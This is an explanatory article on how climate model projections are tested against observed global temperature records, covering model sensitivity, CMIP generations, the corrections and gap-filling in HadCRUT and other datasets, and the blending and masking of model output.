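# Testing climate model projections against the observed global temperature record

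## The comparison and the terms it uses

Climate models calculate how the Earth's temperature responds to greenhouse gases, airborne particles, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Scientists have published projections of global warming from such models since the 1970s, and can now check the models by comparing those projections with several decades of measured temperatures. The comparison needs care because every projection depends on an assumption about emissions, and because global temperature also varies from year to year with no outside cause.

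In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published projections from one of the first modern climate models under three assumed courses of emissions, labelled A, B and C. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year, the model warmed by 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15 °C per decade from 1984 onward under these scenarios, respectively, compared with 0.23 °C per decade in NASA's thermometer record. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, explains that Scenario B came closest to the real build-up of greenhouse gases and other influences, though it was still about 10% too strong. The natural comparison is therefore between Scenario B's 0.29 °C per decade and the observed 0.23 °C, a difference of about a quarter of a degree over four decades.

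Part of that gap does not count against the model, because it arose from Scenario B's assumption of steady growth in halocarbons, a family of industrial greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 later restricted. The model itself probably caused another part, since its long-run warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide was 4.2 °C, at the high end of modern models. Some early projections showed too little warming, including the one in the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its rate of warming was about 28% lower than the observed rate between 1990 and 2016.

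The comparison uses global mean surface temperature, the area-weighted average of air temperature over land and water temperature at the sea surface. Observational records such as HadCRUT report it as an anomaly, meaning the difference from the average of a stated baseline period, often 1850–1900.

### What a climate model computes

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and steps forward in time, solving the equations for motion, heat and moisture in every cell. Hansen's 1988 model had cells of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, with nine layers of air. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) report in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* that models have now reached a resolution of around a quarter of a degree. Many clouds and most turbulence are still smaller than a cell, so modellers represent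 them with approximate formulas fitted partly to observations. Global warming is a result of the calculation, not an input, but modellers know the past temperature record when they choose those formulas, and that knowledge can influence the result through tuning. Models that also simulate the carbon cycle are usually called Earth system models.

A simple energy balance model drops the grid and keeps a single heat budget for the planet:

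$$N = F - \lambda T$$

Here $T$ is the warming since the starting date. $F$ is the forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles), volcanoes or the sun impose, in watts per square metre. The factor $\lambda$ is the extra heat that the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming, and $N$ is the heat still flowing into the climate system, nearly all of it into the ocean. The geochemist Wallace Broecker used a model of this kind for a 1975 projection and assumed that the planet warms fully as soon as carbon dioxide rises, which amounts to setting $N$ to zero. In 1981, Hansen's group added the delay from ocean heat uptake. Simple models remain useful because they need little computing power. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the latest emissions scenarios through 841 versions of one such model, FaIR, to estimate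 their warming before results from the large models were available.

The heat budget also gives the clearest view of the two numbers that summarise how strongly a model warms. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the warming after carbon dioxide has doubled and the climate has settled. At that point $N$ is zero, so ECS equals the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre, divided by $\lambda$. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year, which takes 70 years. The ocean is still absorbing heat then, so

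$$\text{TCR} = \frac{F_{2\times} - N}{\lambda}$$

and TCR is always lower than ECS. Suppose a model has an ECS of 3 °C and a TCR of 1.8 °C. Then $\lambda$ is about 1.23, and the ocean must be taking up roughly 1.5 watts per square metre in year 70. The IPCC's sixth assessment put TCR at a likely 1.4 to 2.2 °C and ECS at a very likely 2 to 5 °C.

Modellers don't set these numbers in a full climate model but measure them with two idealised experiments, one in which carbon dioxide rises 1% a year and one in which it jumps to four times its pre-industrial level. In the second experiment they plot the energy imbalance against the warming over 150 years, extend the fitted line to zero imbalance, and halve the warming at that point to get the value for a doubling. The result is an estimate because $\lambda$ is not quite constant in these models, and Dunne and colleagues now recommend running the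 experiment for 300 years.

Warming over the past century is a transient response, so it constrains TCR much more than ECS. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for scoring climate models, cites recent work in which targeted changes to a model substantially shifted its ECS but left its TCR almost unchanged. It would be hard to distinguish two such versions using the historical temperature record.

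### Forced response and internal variability

The forced response is the part of temperature change that forcing causes. Internal variability is change the climate system produces on its own, such as the irregular swing of the tropical Pacific between warm El Niño and cool La Niña conditions.

Over a decade, forced warming can account for almost all the observed warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster and colleagues, 2026) puts average warming for 2016–2025 at 1.26 °C above 1850–1900 and attributes 1.24 °C of it to human influence, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. The gap can be larger in a single year. By the same paper's estimate, human-induced warming had reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was growing by 0.27 °C per decade, which implies about 1.34 °C for 2024. Observed warming that year was 1.47 °C, according to *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson,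 Shaw and colleagues, 2025). El Niño presumably supplied part of the difference. A good model need not show that extra warmth in 2024, because it generates its own El Niños, and their timing does not follow that of the real ones.

Modellers deal with this by running ensembles, sets of runs from either many models or one model started many times from slightly different conditions. Averaging a large single-model ensemble cancels the random swings and leaves that model's forced response. The spread around the average shows how far variability alone can move a run from that response. The spread of a multi-model ensemble is harder to interpret because it also reflects differences in how the models are built.

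The observed record is like a single model run, so Simpson and colleagues advise against comparing its trend directly with an ensemble mean, because averaging the runs removes their variability. Individual runs offer a like-for-like comparison because they keep that variability.

### Projections, hindcasts and the CMIP generations

A scenario is an assumed future course of emissions, land use and other human influences. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in a *Guest post* for Carbon Brief, stress that scenarios are not forecasts. A projection is a model's temperature forecast that holds only if the scenario's assumed forcing occurs. A hindcast is a model run over years whose temperatures were already known when the model was built. Hindcasts can use observed forcing, which removes one source of error from the test. The advantage of testing projections is that modellers could not have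 adjusted the model to match temperatures that were not yet known.

Most comparisons draw on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments with the same inputs. The main experiment is the historical run, which starts in 1850 and uses observed forcings up to a cut-off year, after which the forcings come from a scenario. The project numbers its phases but skipped 4, so CMIP5 followed CMIP3.

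| Generation | When run | Observed forcings end | Scenarios that follow | Scenario usual in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | about 2004 | 2000 | SRES | A1B |
| CMIP5 | about 2011 | 2005 | RCPs | RCP4.5 |
| CMIP6 | about 2020 | 2014 | SSPs | SSP2-4.5 |
| CMIP7 | from 2026, under way | 2021 | seven new scenarios, "high" to "very low" | none yet; "medium" is closest to SSP2-4.5 |

The running dates of the three older generations come from The Climate Brink's *Comparing climate models with observations*, which gives 2015 as the CMIP6 cut-off; the CMIP6 historical run stops at the end of 2014. For CMIP7, CMIP's *Experiment Setup and Forcings Guidance* gives 1 January 2022 as the start of the medium scenario.

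Modelling centres ran their models after the cut-off year, when some of the temperatures being projected had already been observed. CMIP5 models used scenario forcings from 2006, but the centres ran them around 2011, when temperatures for the intervening years were public. CMIP6 has a similar overlap after 2014. Watson-Parris and colleagues still treat the years since 2015 as "acceptably" out of sample for CMIP6, because modellers developed and tuned those models against earlier observations. That seems reasonable, though it is a weaker guarantee than a forecast made before the temperatures were known.

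CMIP7 will also make it harder to separate a model's own errors from errors in the assumptions it is given. In earlier generations, the scenario experiments prescribed the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, ask centres to run most of the new scenarios from emissions where they can. Each model then calculates its own concentration, so any error in it is partly the model's. Dunne and colleagues report that when CMIP6 models did this for the historical period, their concentrations at the end of 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high.

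As of late 2026, only some results from the new generation, CMIP7, are available. The last inputs for the high and very-low scenarios came out in April and the data portal opened on 4 June, according to CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups*, a log of notices from the project office. CMIP expects more than 30 centres to contribute. About 14 had planned to deliver their historical runs and those two scenarios by 1 July, according to the *2026-02-12 update* (2026) from input4MIPs, the group that distributes the input data. On 16 November the European modelling project EERIE held a seminar, *All things CMIP7* (2026), on results from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit. The ocean and climate research programme CLIVAR has scheduled a three-day workshop for January 2027 to compare the CMIP7 runs available by then with historical trends. Until that work appears, CMIP6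 is the latest generation that can be tested as a whole.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Observations are consistent with a projection if the observed warming could plausibly have occurred were the projection right, given natural variability and the errors in the record. Consistency may be only weak evidence that a projection is accurate, because a projection with a very wide range is hard to contradict, and an ensemble's range can include the observations even when most of its members are too warm.

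Ranking models by how well they fit the record requires a score, and the ranking can change with the variable or period chosen. Two models may both be consistent with the record even if one tracks it more closely, and over a short period the closer fit may be luck.

It is harder still to judge whether a projection of the future deserves belief, because nobody can check it yet and a good match with past observations does not show that it is right. Broecker's 1975 projection stayed reasonably close to the observations for a few decades, even though his model had no ocean delay, included no greenhouse gas other than carbon dioxide, and left out the cooling effect of aerosols. Hausfather notes that the warming from the other gases and the cooling from aerosols have largely cancelled since 1970. A test in 2000 would probably have found little wrong with the projection, but there was no guarantee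 that the cancellation would last.

In their protocol, Watson-Parris and colleagues use the warming since 2014 as a falsification test. Because this warming is a single number, it is not a reliable way to rank the models that pass. They score models separately on a range of variables. They call the link between those scores and accuracy in 2050 "a working hypothesis", to be tested as observations accumulate. They regard agreement with the recent record as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a mid-century projection.

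### Where a mismatch can come from

Simpson and colleagues list five possible reasons for a gap between modelled and observed trends:

1. The model's response to forcing is wrong. A model with too high a TCR will warm too fast even with perfect inputs.
2. The model misrepresents internal variability. If its natural swings are too small, its runs will cluster too tightly and may exclude the observed trend even though the forced trend is right.
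3. The forcings that modellers prescribed are wrong. This happens even with historical data: in February 2026 the CMIP office told centres of a discontinuity in the CMIP7 ozone dataset. The corrected version contains about 10% more ozone over the historical period, and the office asked centres to repeat their historical runs if they could.
4. The observations are biased, or their stated uncertainty is too small. The switch from ships to buoys for measuring sea temperature introduced one such bias.
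5. The method of comparison is at fault, for example because it sets air temperature over the ocean in the model against water temperature in the record.

A line of algebra shows how the first four combine. Write $R(F)$ for the real climate's response to the real forcing, $R_m(F_m)$ for the model's response to the forcing it received, $V$ and $V_m$ for the internal variability in each, and $e$ for the error in the observations. The gap between the record and one model run is then

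$$T_{obs} - T_{run} = [R(F) - R_m(F)] + [R_m(F) - R_m(F_m)] + [V - V_m] + e$$

Only the first bracket is an error in the model's response, while the second comes from the inputs. The third will almost never be zero, even for a perfect model, so the test must determine whether it is larger than variability can explain. The fifth reason on the list is not in the equation because it concerns the left-hand side, where the subtraction makes sense only if both terms measure the same thing.

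A single gap between projected and observed temperature cannot determine four unknown terms. The terms can also offset each other, so agreement needs checking as much as disagreement does. Simpson and colleagues count the long-term rise in global mean temperature among the models' successes, but add that most models produce it with more warming in the tropical Pacific than was observed.

The following steps examine these sources in a different order from the list, starting with the observed record and the method of comparison, then the forcings, then internal variability. The model's response to forcing comes last because it is the hardest to observe directly, and a mismatch is evidence against it only to the extent that the other sources do not explain the mismatch.

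## Choosing the observed temperature record

The observed temperature has its own error, the term $e$ in the equation above, and the size of this error depends on which record a test uses. Several groups publish global records based on largely the same thermometer readings, but they correct the readings and treat unmeasured regions differently. These choices have little effect on a trend over a century but can double one over fifteen years.

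The UK Met Office and the University of East Anglia produce one of the most widely cited records. At the end of 2020, they replaced its fourth version, HadCRUT4, with HadCRUT5. The change raised their estimate of warming between 1850 and 2018 from 0.91 to 1.07 °C, according to Skeptical Science's *Major update to HadCRUT global temperature data set*. The extra 0.16 °C came from corrections to ship measurements and a new treatment of places without thermometers.

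### How HadCRUT4 turned readings into a global average

Morice, Kennedy and colleagues described the method in 2012 in *Quantifying uncertainties in global and regional temperature change*. They first converted each land station's monthly temperature to an anomaly from that station's own 1961–1990 average, so that a mountain station and a valley station could be averaged together. They treated sea-surface temperatures from ships and buoys in a similar way. They then averaged the anomalies within grid cells measuring 5 degrees of latitude by 5 degrees of longitude. In coastal cells they weighted land and sea by area, but gave land at least a quarter of the weight so that an island station would still affect the cell's average. Finally, they calculated an area-weighted average for each hemisphere and took the mean of the two.

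HadCRUT4 left grid cells with no measurements empty, which let users trace every value back to actual observations. It was the only one of the four leading records of its day to do this.

Some measurement errors are random and mostly cancel in a global average. Others persist for years and can create a false trend, as when a station moves or a whole class of ships reads too warm. To represent these persistent errors, Morice and colleagues issued HadCRUT4 as an ensemble of 100 versions, which describe the same weather and differ only in their assumed measurement biases. For each land station, for example, they added errors that change in steps at random dates, on average once every 40 years, with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The steps imitate station moves and instrument changes that earlier checks had missed. Each version also has its own randomly drawn corrections for ships and buoys,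 and its own allowance for growing cities, which can only make the uncorrected readings too warm.

Users can repeat a calculation on all 100 versions and look at the spread to see how far such biases could affect the result. HadCRUT4 shows warming of 0.074 °C per decade from 1901 to 2010 and 0.169 °C per decade from 1979 to 2010, and the spread across the versions was small compared with either trend. The ensemble could not represent biases that nobody had thought of, or the effect of the method itself, so the team advised users to check their results against other records.

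### Why empty Arctic cells lower the trend

Averaging only the cells that contain data amounts to assuming that the empty cells warm at the average rate of the rest. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the globe is missing, the observed part warms at a rate $b_o$ and the missing part at a rate $b_m$. The error in the global trend is then

$$b_o - [(1-f)\,b_o + f\,b_m] = f\,(b_o - b_m)$$

Gaps in coverage bias the trend only if the missing regions warm at a different rate from everywhere else, as the Arctic does. Skeptical Science's *Cowtan and Way 2014* estimates that the part of the Arctic missing from HadCRUT4 covered about 2.5% of the Earth's surface but caused a little over half of the total bias from missing coverage. If a region of that size warms 1 °C per decade faster than the observed area, leaving it out lowers the global trend by 0.025 °C per decade.

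The grid made the problem worse because its cells narrow towards the poles. Hausfather (2020), in *Why the new Met Office temperature record shows faster warming since 1970s*, points out that a cell at 80 degrees north has only about a fifth of the area of one at the equator. A polar station therefore covers a much smaller area of the map than a tropical one.

*Coverage bias in the HadCRUT4 temperature series* (Cowtan and Way, 2014) is the best-known attempt to fill the gaps in HadCRUT4, which covered about 84% of the globe in recent decades. The largest gaps were at the poles and over Africa. One of the paper's two methods was kriging, a statistical method that estimates a missing value as a weighted average of the observed ones. The weights depend on how strongly temperatures at different distances vary together, and far from any observation the estimate approaches the global mean.

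The second was a hybrid method that used satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere. Satellites see nearly the whole planet, but they do not measure the surface. Cowtan and Way therefore took the difference between surface and satellite temperature wherever both existed, spread that difference over the gaps by kriging, and added the satellite temperature back:

$$T_{hybrid} = \text{krig}(T_{surface} - s\,T_{satellite}) + s\,T_{satellite}$$

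The scale factor $s$, which they set to 1, allows the two layers of air to vary by different amounts. They matched the satellite data to the surface readings again every month, so a slow drift in the satellites could not affect the result.

They tested both methods by hiding cells near the edges of the gaps and reconstructing their temperatures. When they hid everything within 600 km of an empty cell, the typical error in the average over the hidden cells was 0.043 °C if they left the cells out, 0.023 °C with kriging and 0.018 °C with the hybrid. In a harder test, which projected the errors into the regions that actually had no data, kriging was barely better than leaving the gaps empty, while the hybrid still cut the error by about 40%.

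For 1997 to 2012, HadCRUT4 warmed by 0.046 °C per decade. The trend rose to 0.108 °C per decade when the gaps in coverage were filled by kriging, and to 0.119 with the hybrid method. About 0.018 of the increase came from moving the baseline to 1981–2010. Arctic coverage changed during the period, and with an older baseline, losing a cell in a region that has since warmed a lot lowers the average. The rest of the increase came from filling the gaps.

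These trends have standard errors of about 0.07 °C per decade, mostly because of El Niño, so none differs clearly from zero. The differences between the trends are much less uncertain, because all the series include the same El Niños. Cowtan and Way also found that start dates around 1997 and 1998 were close to the worst possible choice. Incomplete coverage made HadCRUT4 too warm at the end of the 1990s and too cool after 2005, and a strong El Niño also raised temperatures at the start.

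### Buckets, engine rooms and buoys

Water covers most of the planet, so a small error in sea temperature matters more than a large one at a few land stations. The sea temperature errors come from changes in how ships' crews measured it, and each change needs its own correction.

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, sailors measured sea temperature by hauling a bucket of water onto the deck and putting a thermometer in it. Evaporation cooled the water, so the readings are too cold. Analysts calculate the cooling with a physical model of the bucket and add it back to the readings. The size of the correction depends on whether the bucket was wood or canvas, and logbooks often don't record this.

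Later, crews increasingly measured the temperature of water drawn in to cool the ship's engines. This water picks up heat on board, so the readings are too warm. A sudden move from buckets to engine intakes at the start of the Second World War produced a false jump in the raw data. After the war, many uninsulated buckets came back into use, which produced a false drop. HadCRUT4 was the first version of the record to correct for those post-war buckets, so its temperatures from the mid-1940s to the 1960s are higher than its predecessor's.

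The last big change was the spread of drifting buoys from the end of the twentieth century. Buoys sit in the water and read about 0.12 °C lower than ships. If their share of the readings rises from 10% to 70%, the average falls by 0.07 °C even if the ocean's temperature stays the same. Spread over fifteen years, that drop creates a false cooling trend of about 0.05 °C per decade.

Karl, Arguez and colleagues (2015), at the US agency NOAA, corrected for this in *Possible artifacts of data biases in the recent global surface warming hiatus*. They estimated the 0.12 °C offset from ships and buoys that took measurements close together, and added it to the buoy readings. Subtracting it from the ship readings instead would have given the same trend. They also gave buoy readings more weight, because buoys are more precise, and continued the correction of ship data to the present instead of stopping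 it in the 1940s. With these changes and more land stations, NOAA's global trend for 1998 to 2012 rose from 0.039 to 0.086 °C per decade. The size and timing of the revision made it central to the dispute over the slow warming of those years.

An independent check requires a record made with the same type of instrument throughout. Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records*, built separate series from buoys alone, from satellites alone and from Argo floats, robotic probes that drift through the ocean and surface regularly. NOAA's revision had raised the ocean trend over the previous 19 years from 0.07 to 0.12 °C per decade, and the higher figure generally agreed with all three series. The old NOAA record was too cool, and the ocean data in HadCRUT4 were also too cool, by a smaller margin. The buoy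 comparison alone would be weak evidence, because NOAA's record includes data from the same buoys, but the float and satellite data are largely separate. The check covers only about two decades, and no comparable check exists for the years when ships' crews measured water temperature in buckets and engine rooms.

With its next ocean dataset, HadSST4, the Met Office also found that the warm bias in engine-room readings had been shrinking since the 1950s and 1960s, which hides part of any real warming.

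Together, the adjustments reduce the warming trend over the whole record, because raising the early bucket readings outweighs the other corrections. Morice, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850*, note that the ocean corrections reduce net warming compared with the raw measurements.

### What HadCRUT5 changed

HadCRUT5 combines the new ocean data with data from 7,983 land stations, up from 4,842. The extra stations hardly affected the global land average, since most are in regions that already had good coverage. Hausfather attributes about half of the added warming to the ocean corrections and the rest to filling gaps.

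The gap-filling method is closely related to Cowtan and Way's kriging. It also treats sea ice as land, so the estimate for the frozen Arctic Ocean comes from air temperatures at surrounding stations rather than from distant open water. It differs from the earlier work in two ways that matter for testing. It accounts for how reliable the data in each cell are, and it re-estimates cells that have some data as well as those with none. Cells stay empty where observations constrain the estimate too weakly, but coverage has still exceeded 97% since the 1960s.

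The Met Office also publishes a version that leaves the gaps unfilled. Users need to say which version they mean, because the unfilled one still has most of the old coverage problem.

Relative to the late nineteenth century, HadCRUT5 is around 0.1 °C warmer than HadCRUT4 for much of the past 50 years and up to 0.2 °C warmer in the most recent years. This growing difference adds roughly 0.02 °C per decade to the trend since the 1970s. HadCRUT5 is the fastest-warming record for 1979 to 2018, though only by a little, whereas HadCRUT4 was among the slowest. Cowtan and Way stopped updating their own series in June 2021 and direct users to HadCRUT5 in *Coverage bias in the HadCRUT4 temperature record*.

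The revision changed official assessments too. The IPCC's estimate of warming rose between its fifth and sixth reports, and it attributed about 0.1 °C of the increase to new methods and datasets and 0.19 °C to further warming between the reports. Repeating an older comparison of models with HadCRUT4 using HadCRUT5 instead should therefore close part of the gap.

### How the current records differ

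Besides HadCRUT5, the most commonly used records are NASA's GISTEMP, NOAAGlobalTemp, ERA5 and Berkeley Earth, which comes from an independent research group of the same name. ERA5 is a reanalysis. To produce it, the European weather centre ECMWF runs a weather model over past decades and continually adjusts it towards many kinds of observations. ERA5 therefore gives a temperature for every location, but over the ocean it uses air temperature, whereas the other records use water temperature.

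| Record | Ocean data | Treatment of gaps | Trend, 1979–2018 | Chance of a record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT5 | HadSST4 | statistical model of how nearby temperatures vary together | highest of the five | too close to call |
| GISTEMP | ERSST (NOAA) | stations count for up to 1,200 km, less with distance | close to HadCRUT5 | likely |
| NOAAGlobalTemp | ERSST (NOAA) | typical regional patterns; polar gaps left in the version of that time | lower | too close to call |
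| Berkeley Earth | HadSST | kriging | close to HadCRUT5 | 97% |
| ERA5 | reanalysis input | weather model | close to HadCRUT5 | under 20% |

The trend comparison comes from Hausfather and uses the versions of the temperature records available in 2020. NOAA has since extended its record over the poles. The Climatic Research Unit at East Anglia reports that HadCRUT5 shows warming of about 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s.

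The five records are not independent because some of them share source data. GISTEMP and NOAAGlobalTemp use the same ocean data and the same collection of land stations, and Berkeley Earth shares its ocean source with HadCRUT5. If two records depend on the same correction for engine-intake readings, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The last column comes from Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, published on 3 November. In all six datasets he follows, these five and Japan's JRA-3Q, January to September 2026 was the second-warmest such period, behind 2024. A very strong El Niño was pushing temperatures up towards the end of the year, and he expected 2026 to finish at about 1.52 °C above pre-industrial levels, almost level with 2024. The chance of a new record was 67% for the average of the six datasets, but ranged from under 20% in ERA5 to 97% in Berkeley Earth.

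Both figures can be reasonable. A year sets a record if it is warmer than 2024 in the same dataset, and the difference between two nearly equal years may be only a few hundredths of a degree. Estimates for a single year differ by at least that much between datasets, for instance because their methods give different Arctic temperatures. A model test that depended on whether 2026 was the warmest year would therefore depend mainly on the choice of dataset. That choice matters much less when testing the trend since 1979, because changing the last year of a four-decade record by a few hundredths of a degree has little effect on the slope.

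### The cold ocean of the early twentieth century

Records disagree more about the decades before 1940. According to Morice and colleagues, NOAA's ocean data are cooler than HadSST4 from early in the twentieth century to the start of the Second World War, especially in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. They attribute the difference to uncertainty about bucket measurements of sea temperature.

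Ocean temperature records for the early twentieth century may be too cold. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, estimated global temperature once from land data only and once from ocean data only, using climate model runs to learn how each relates to the global mean. The two estimates agree closely in every period except 1900 to 1930, when the ocean-based one is about 0.26 °C colder on average. The models' internal variability does not produce that kind of gap between land and sea. Data from coastal weather stations and natural archives of past climate also point to an error in the ocean readings.

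Using models to correct the temperature record is a weakness if the record is then used to test models, because adjusting it until land and ocean fit together as they do in simulations creates some of the agreement in advance. The coastal and natural evidence does not have this problem, and it makes a real bias likely, though the exact size of the bias is less certain. The published error ranges could plausibly fail to cover this bias. Morice and colleagues acknowledge that their ocean uncertainties do not explicitly account for errors shared by a whole national fleet, such as those from a common type of bucket or way of rounding.

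The effect of a cold bias in the early twentieth century depends on the period tested. If the global mean is 0.1 °C too cold from 1901 to 1930, a straight-line trend from 1901 to 2010 is about 0.01 °C per decade too high, roughly a seventh of the HadCRUT4 trend. The bias would also exaggerate the warming between 1910 and 1940, which models have not reproduced well, and make natural variability look larger than it is. It does not affect trends that start in 1970. Sippel and colleagues found that it also does not affect total warming since the mid-nineteenth century, which depends on the two ends of the record.

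### Carrying the uncertainty into a test

The rule is to run the whole test on every member of one record's ensemble, add the errors that the ensemble leaves out, and then repeat the test with records built by other methods.

The calculation has to run member by member because the biases persist. A version that is too warm in 2005 is probably too warm in 2006 as well. Treating each year's error bar as independent would make the trend look more certain than it is. If $b_i$ is the trend in member $i$, the variance of the observed trend from measurement error is

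$$\sigma_e^2 = \text{Var}(b_i) + \sigma_{rest}^2$$

The contents of the second term depend on the product. For HadCRUT4, it includes random measurement error, sampling error within cells and the effect of missing cells, which the Met Office Hadley Centre lists separately from the 100 members. The 200 members of the filled version of HadCRUT5 already include most of these, so only a small term remains for the cells that are still empty. Internal variability does not belong in $\sigma_e$, because every record includes the same El Niños and variability therefore cannot explain why two records differ.

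The choice of baseline also affects the uncertainty. According to the Climatic Research Unit, the HadCRUT5 average for 2016–2025 is 0.92 ± 0.03 °C above the 1961–1990 average but 1.28 ± 0.10 °C above the late nineteenth-century average. Most of the larger uncertainty comes from the sparse early data. A test of warming since 1970 should use a modern baseline to avoid including that uncertainty.

No ensemble covers the choice of method, so the other records are also necessary. For 1998 to 2012, the IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Box 3.1, Figure 1* plots the HadCRUT5 trends as a histogram beside those of the models and shows the trends from other records as separate markers. The records share so much data that averaging them and shrinking the error as if they were independent would be a mistake. It is better to name the main record before running the test and report the result for each of the others.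 If a model passes with one credible record and fails with another, the observations are not yet good enough to decide whether it passes.

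## Putting model output and observations on the same footing

A temperature record is the result of a particular calculation, and a fair test applies the same calculation to the model's output. This means blending air and water temperatures, leaving out places where nobody took measurements, converting to anomalies, choosing a baseline and deciding which runs to count. Most of these steps shift the comparison by at most a few tenths of a degree, but the disputed mismatches are often that small.

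### Blending air and water temperatures

Comparisons usually use near-surface air temperature from the models everywhere, whereas the observed records use water temperature at sea. In the models, air over the ocean warms slightly faster than the water below it. In *Reconciled climate response estimates from climate models and the energy budget*, Richardson, Cowtan and colleagues (2016) suggest that the air warms more because it tends to be a little cooler than the surface, and extra carbon dioxide and water vapour reduce that difference.

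Cowtan, Hausfather and colleagues (2015), in *Robust comparison of climate models with observations*, measured the effect in 84 runs of 36 CMIP5 models. In each grid cell they calculated

$$w = (1 - f_o) + f_o f_i, \qquad T_{blend} = w\,T_{air} + (1 - w)\,T_{water}$$

Here $f_o$ is the fraction of the cell that is ocean, $f_i$ is the fraction of that ocean under ice, and $w$ is the weight given to air temperature. Sea ice counts as land because it insulates the air from the water. A cell that is 60% ocean, with half of that frozen, has a $w$ of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

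The sea ice edge causes a further problem because the records blend anomalies rather than actual temperatures. Suppose the air over a patch of ice averaged −20 °C in the baseline period and has since warmed to −14 °C, an anomaly of +6 °C. The water under the ice has stayed at its freezing point, about −1.8 °C. When the ice melts, the calculation switches to the water's anomaly, which is close to zero, so the patch seems to cool by about 6 °C.

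In the models, blending actual temperatures gave about 95% of the warming in air temperature, and blending anomalies gave about 91%. When Cowtan and colleagues held the ice edge fixed, the two methods agreed, which confirms that melting ice causes the difference.

A reduction of 7%, midway between these results, is a reasonable round figure. A model whose air temperature warms by 0.20 °C per decade then has a blended trend of

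$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.07) = 0.186 \text{ °C per decade}$$

If the observed trend is 0.18 °C per decade, the gap falls from 0.020 to 0.006 °C per decade. When a mismatch is small, a small correction to the trend can remove most of it.

For a more exact comparison, Cowtan and colleagues put the model output through HadCRUT4's gridding and averaging steps. They used air temperatures only from cells with some land, used water temperatures only from cells with no more than 5% sea ice, and removed cells without observations. This treatment accounted for 38% of the difference in trend between models and observations over 1975–2014. Against model air temperatures alone, the observations for 2011 to 2013 fell below the middle 90% of runs. After the treatment, they lay at the lower end of that range in 2011 and 2012 and inside it in 2013.

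The data files also need checking. Cowtan and colleagues later listed four models whose ocean temperature files contain a constant value over land instead of a blank, and in three of them the constant is 0 K. Averaging coastal cells without removing those values gives ocean temperatures that are far too low.

Model output prepared in this way can be compared only with the record whose method it copies. To compare several records at once, researchers can instead use the models to adjust each record into an estimate of global air temperature. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes real air and water temperatures differ as they do in the models. Lewis (2016) objected that the Richardson paper's correction came purely from simulations and that observations suggest a much smaller bias. The IPCC's sixth assessment concluded that long-term warming in global air temperature differs by at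 most 10% from warming in the combined air and water record, with low confidence about which is larger.

That objection applies to adjusting the observations but much less to blending the model output. A model's blended temperature is calculated from its own air and water temperatures, so it is the right quantity to compare with a blended record even if the model gets the difference between air and water temperatures wrong. Blending the model output is therefore the safer choice for a consistency test.

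### Masking the model to match the observations

Masking means that, before averaging, we delete model data for every month and place where the observations have none. It matters most for long comparisons with HadCRUT4, which leaves out much of the fast-warming Arctic.

Richardson and colleagues measured the combined effect of blending and masking on warming between 1861–1880 and 2000–2009. HadCRUT4 warmed by 0.75 °C over that time. The models' median warming was 0.93 °C using air temperature everywhere, but 0.73 °C after blending and masking. They estimated the typical difference between the two treatments at 24%, with about 9 percentage points from blending and 15 from masking. Coverage has improved since the nineteenth century, so the combined effect fell to about 15% for 1970–2010.

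The same correction changes estimates of TCR from past warming. These estimates divide the observed warming by the change in forcing and multiply by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide:

$$\text{TCR} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

With HadCRUT4, the result was 1.34 °C. This was at the 7th percentile of the models when Richardson and colleagues applied the formula to simulated air temperatures, but at the 33rd percentile when they applied it to blended and masked temperatures. Raising the observed value by 24% gives 1.66 °C for global air temperature, with a range of 1.0 to 3.3 °C that mostly reflects uncertainty about the forcing. The shift from the 7th to the 33rd percentile is the stronger finding because it does not depend on an assumption about the real difference between air and water temperatures.

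Masking also hides a model's errors in the regions it removes. If a model is right elsewhere but its Arctic warms too slowly, deleting most of the Arctic cells will make it agree well with the incomplete record, even though its full global average temperature rises too slowly.

Model output doesn't need to be masked when it is compared with a record whose gaps have been filled, but the filling is less reliable where early data are sparse. Richardson and colleagues preferred the unfilled HadCRUT4 because filling the early gaps can distort a comparison with models. It is reasonable to compare the filled HadCRUT5 with unmasked model output in a test that starts in 1970, but for one that starts in the nineteenth century, it is safer to use the unfilled version and mask the model output.

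### Why the comparison uses anomalies

Hawkins and Sutton (2016), in *Connecting climate model projections of global temperature change with the real world*, found that the average global temperatures simulated by CMIP5 models differ by up to 3 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. This 3 °C range is more than twice the warming since the late nineteenth century. The actual average for 1961–1990 was about 14.0 °C, give or take half a degree.

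The disagreement arises because global temperature depends on a balance between many processes, and modellers cannot tune all of them at once. They prioritize the balance between incoming and outgoing energy at the top of the atmosphere. If that balance is wrong, the model's climate drifts even without forcing, leaving no stable baseline for measuring warming.

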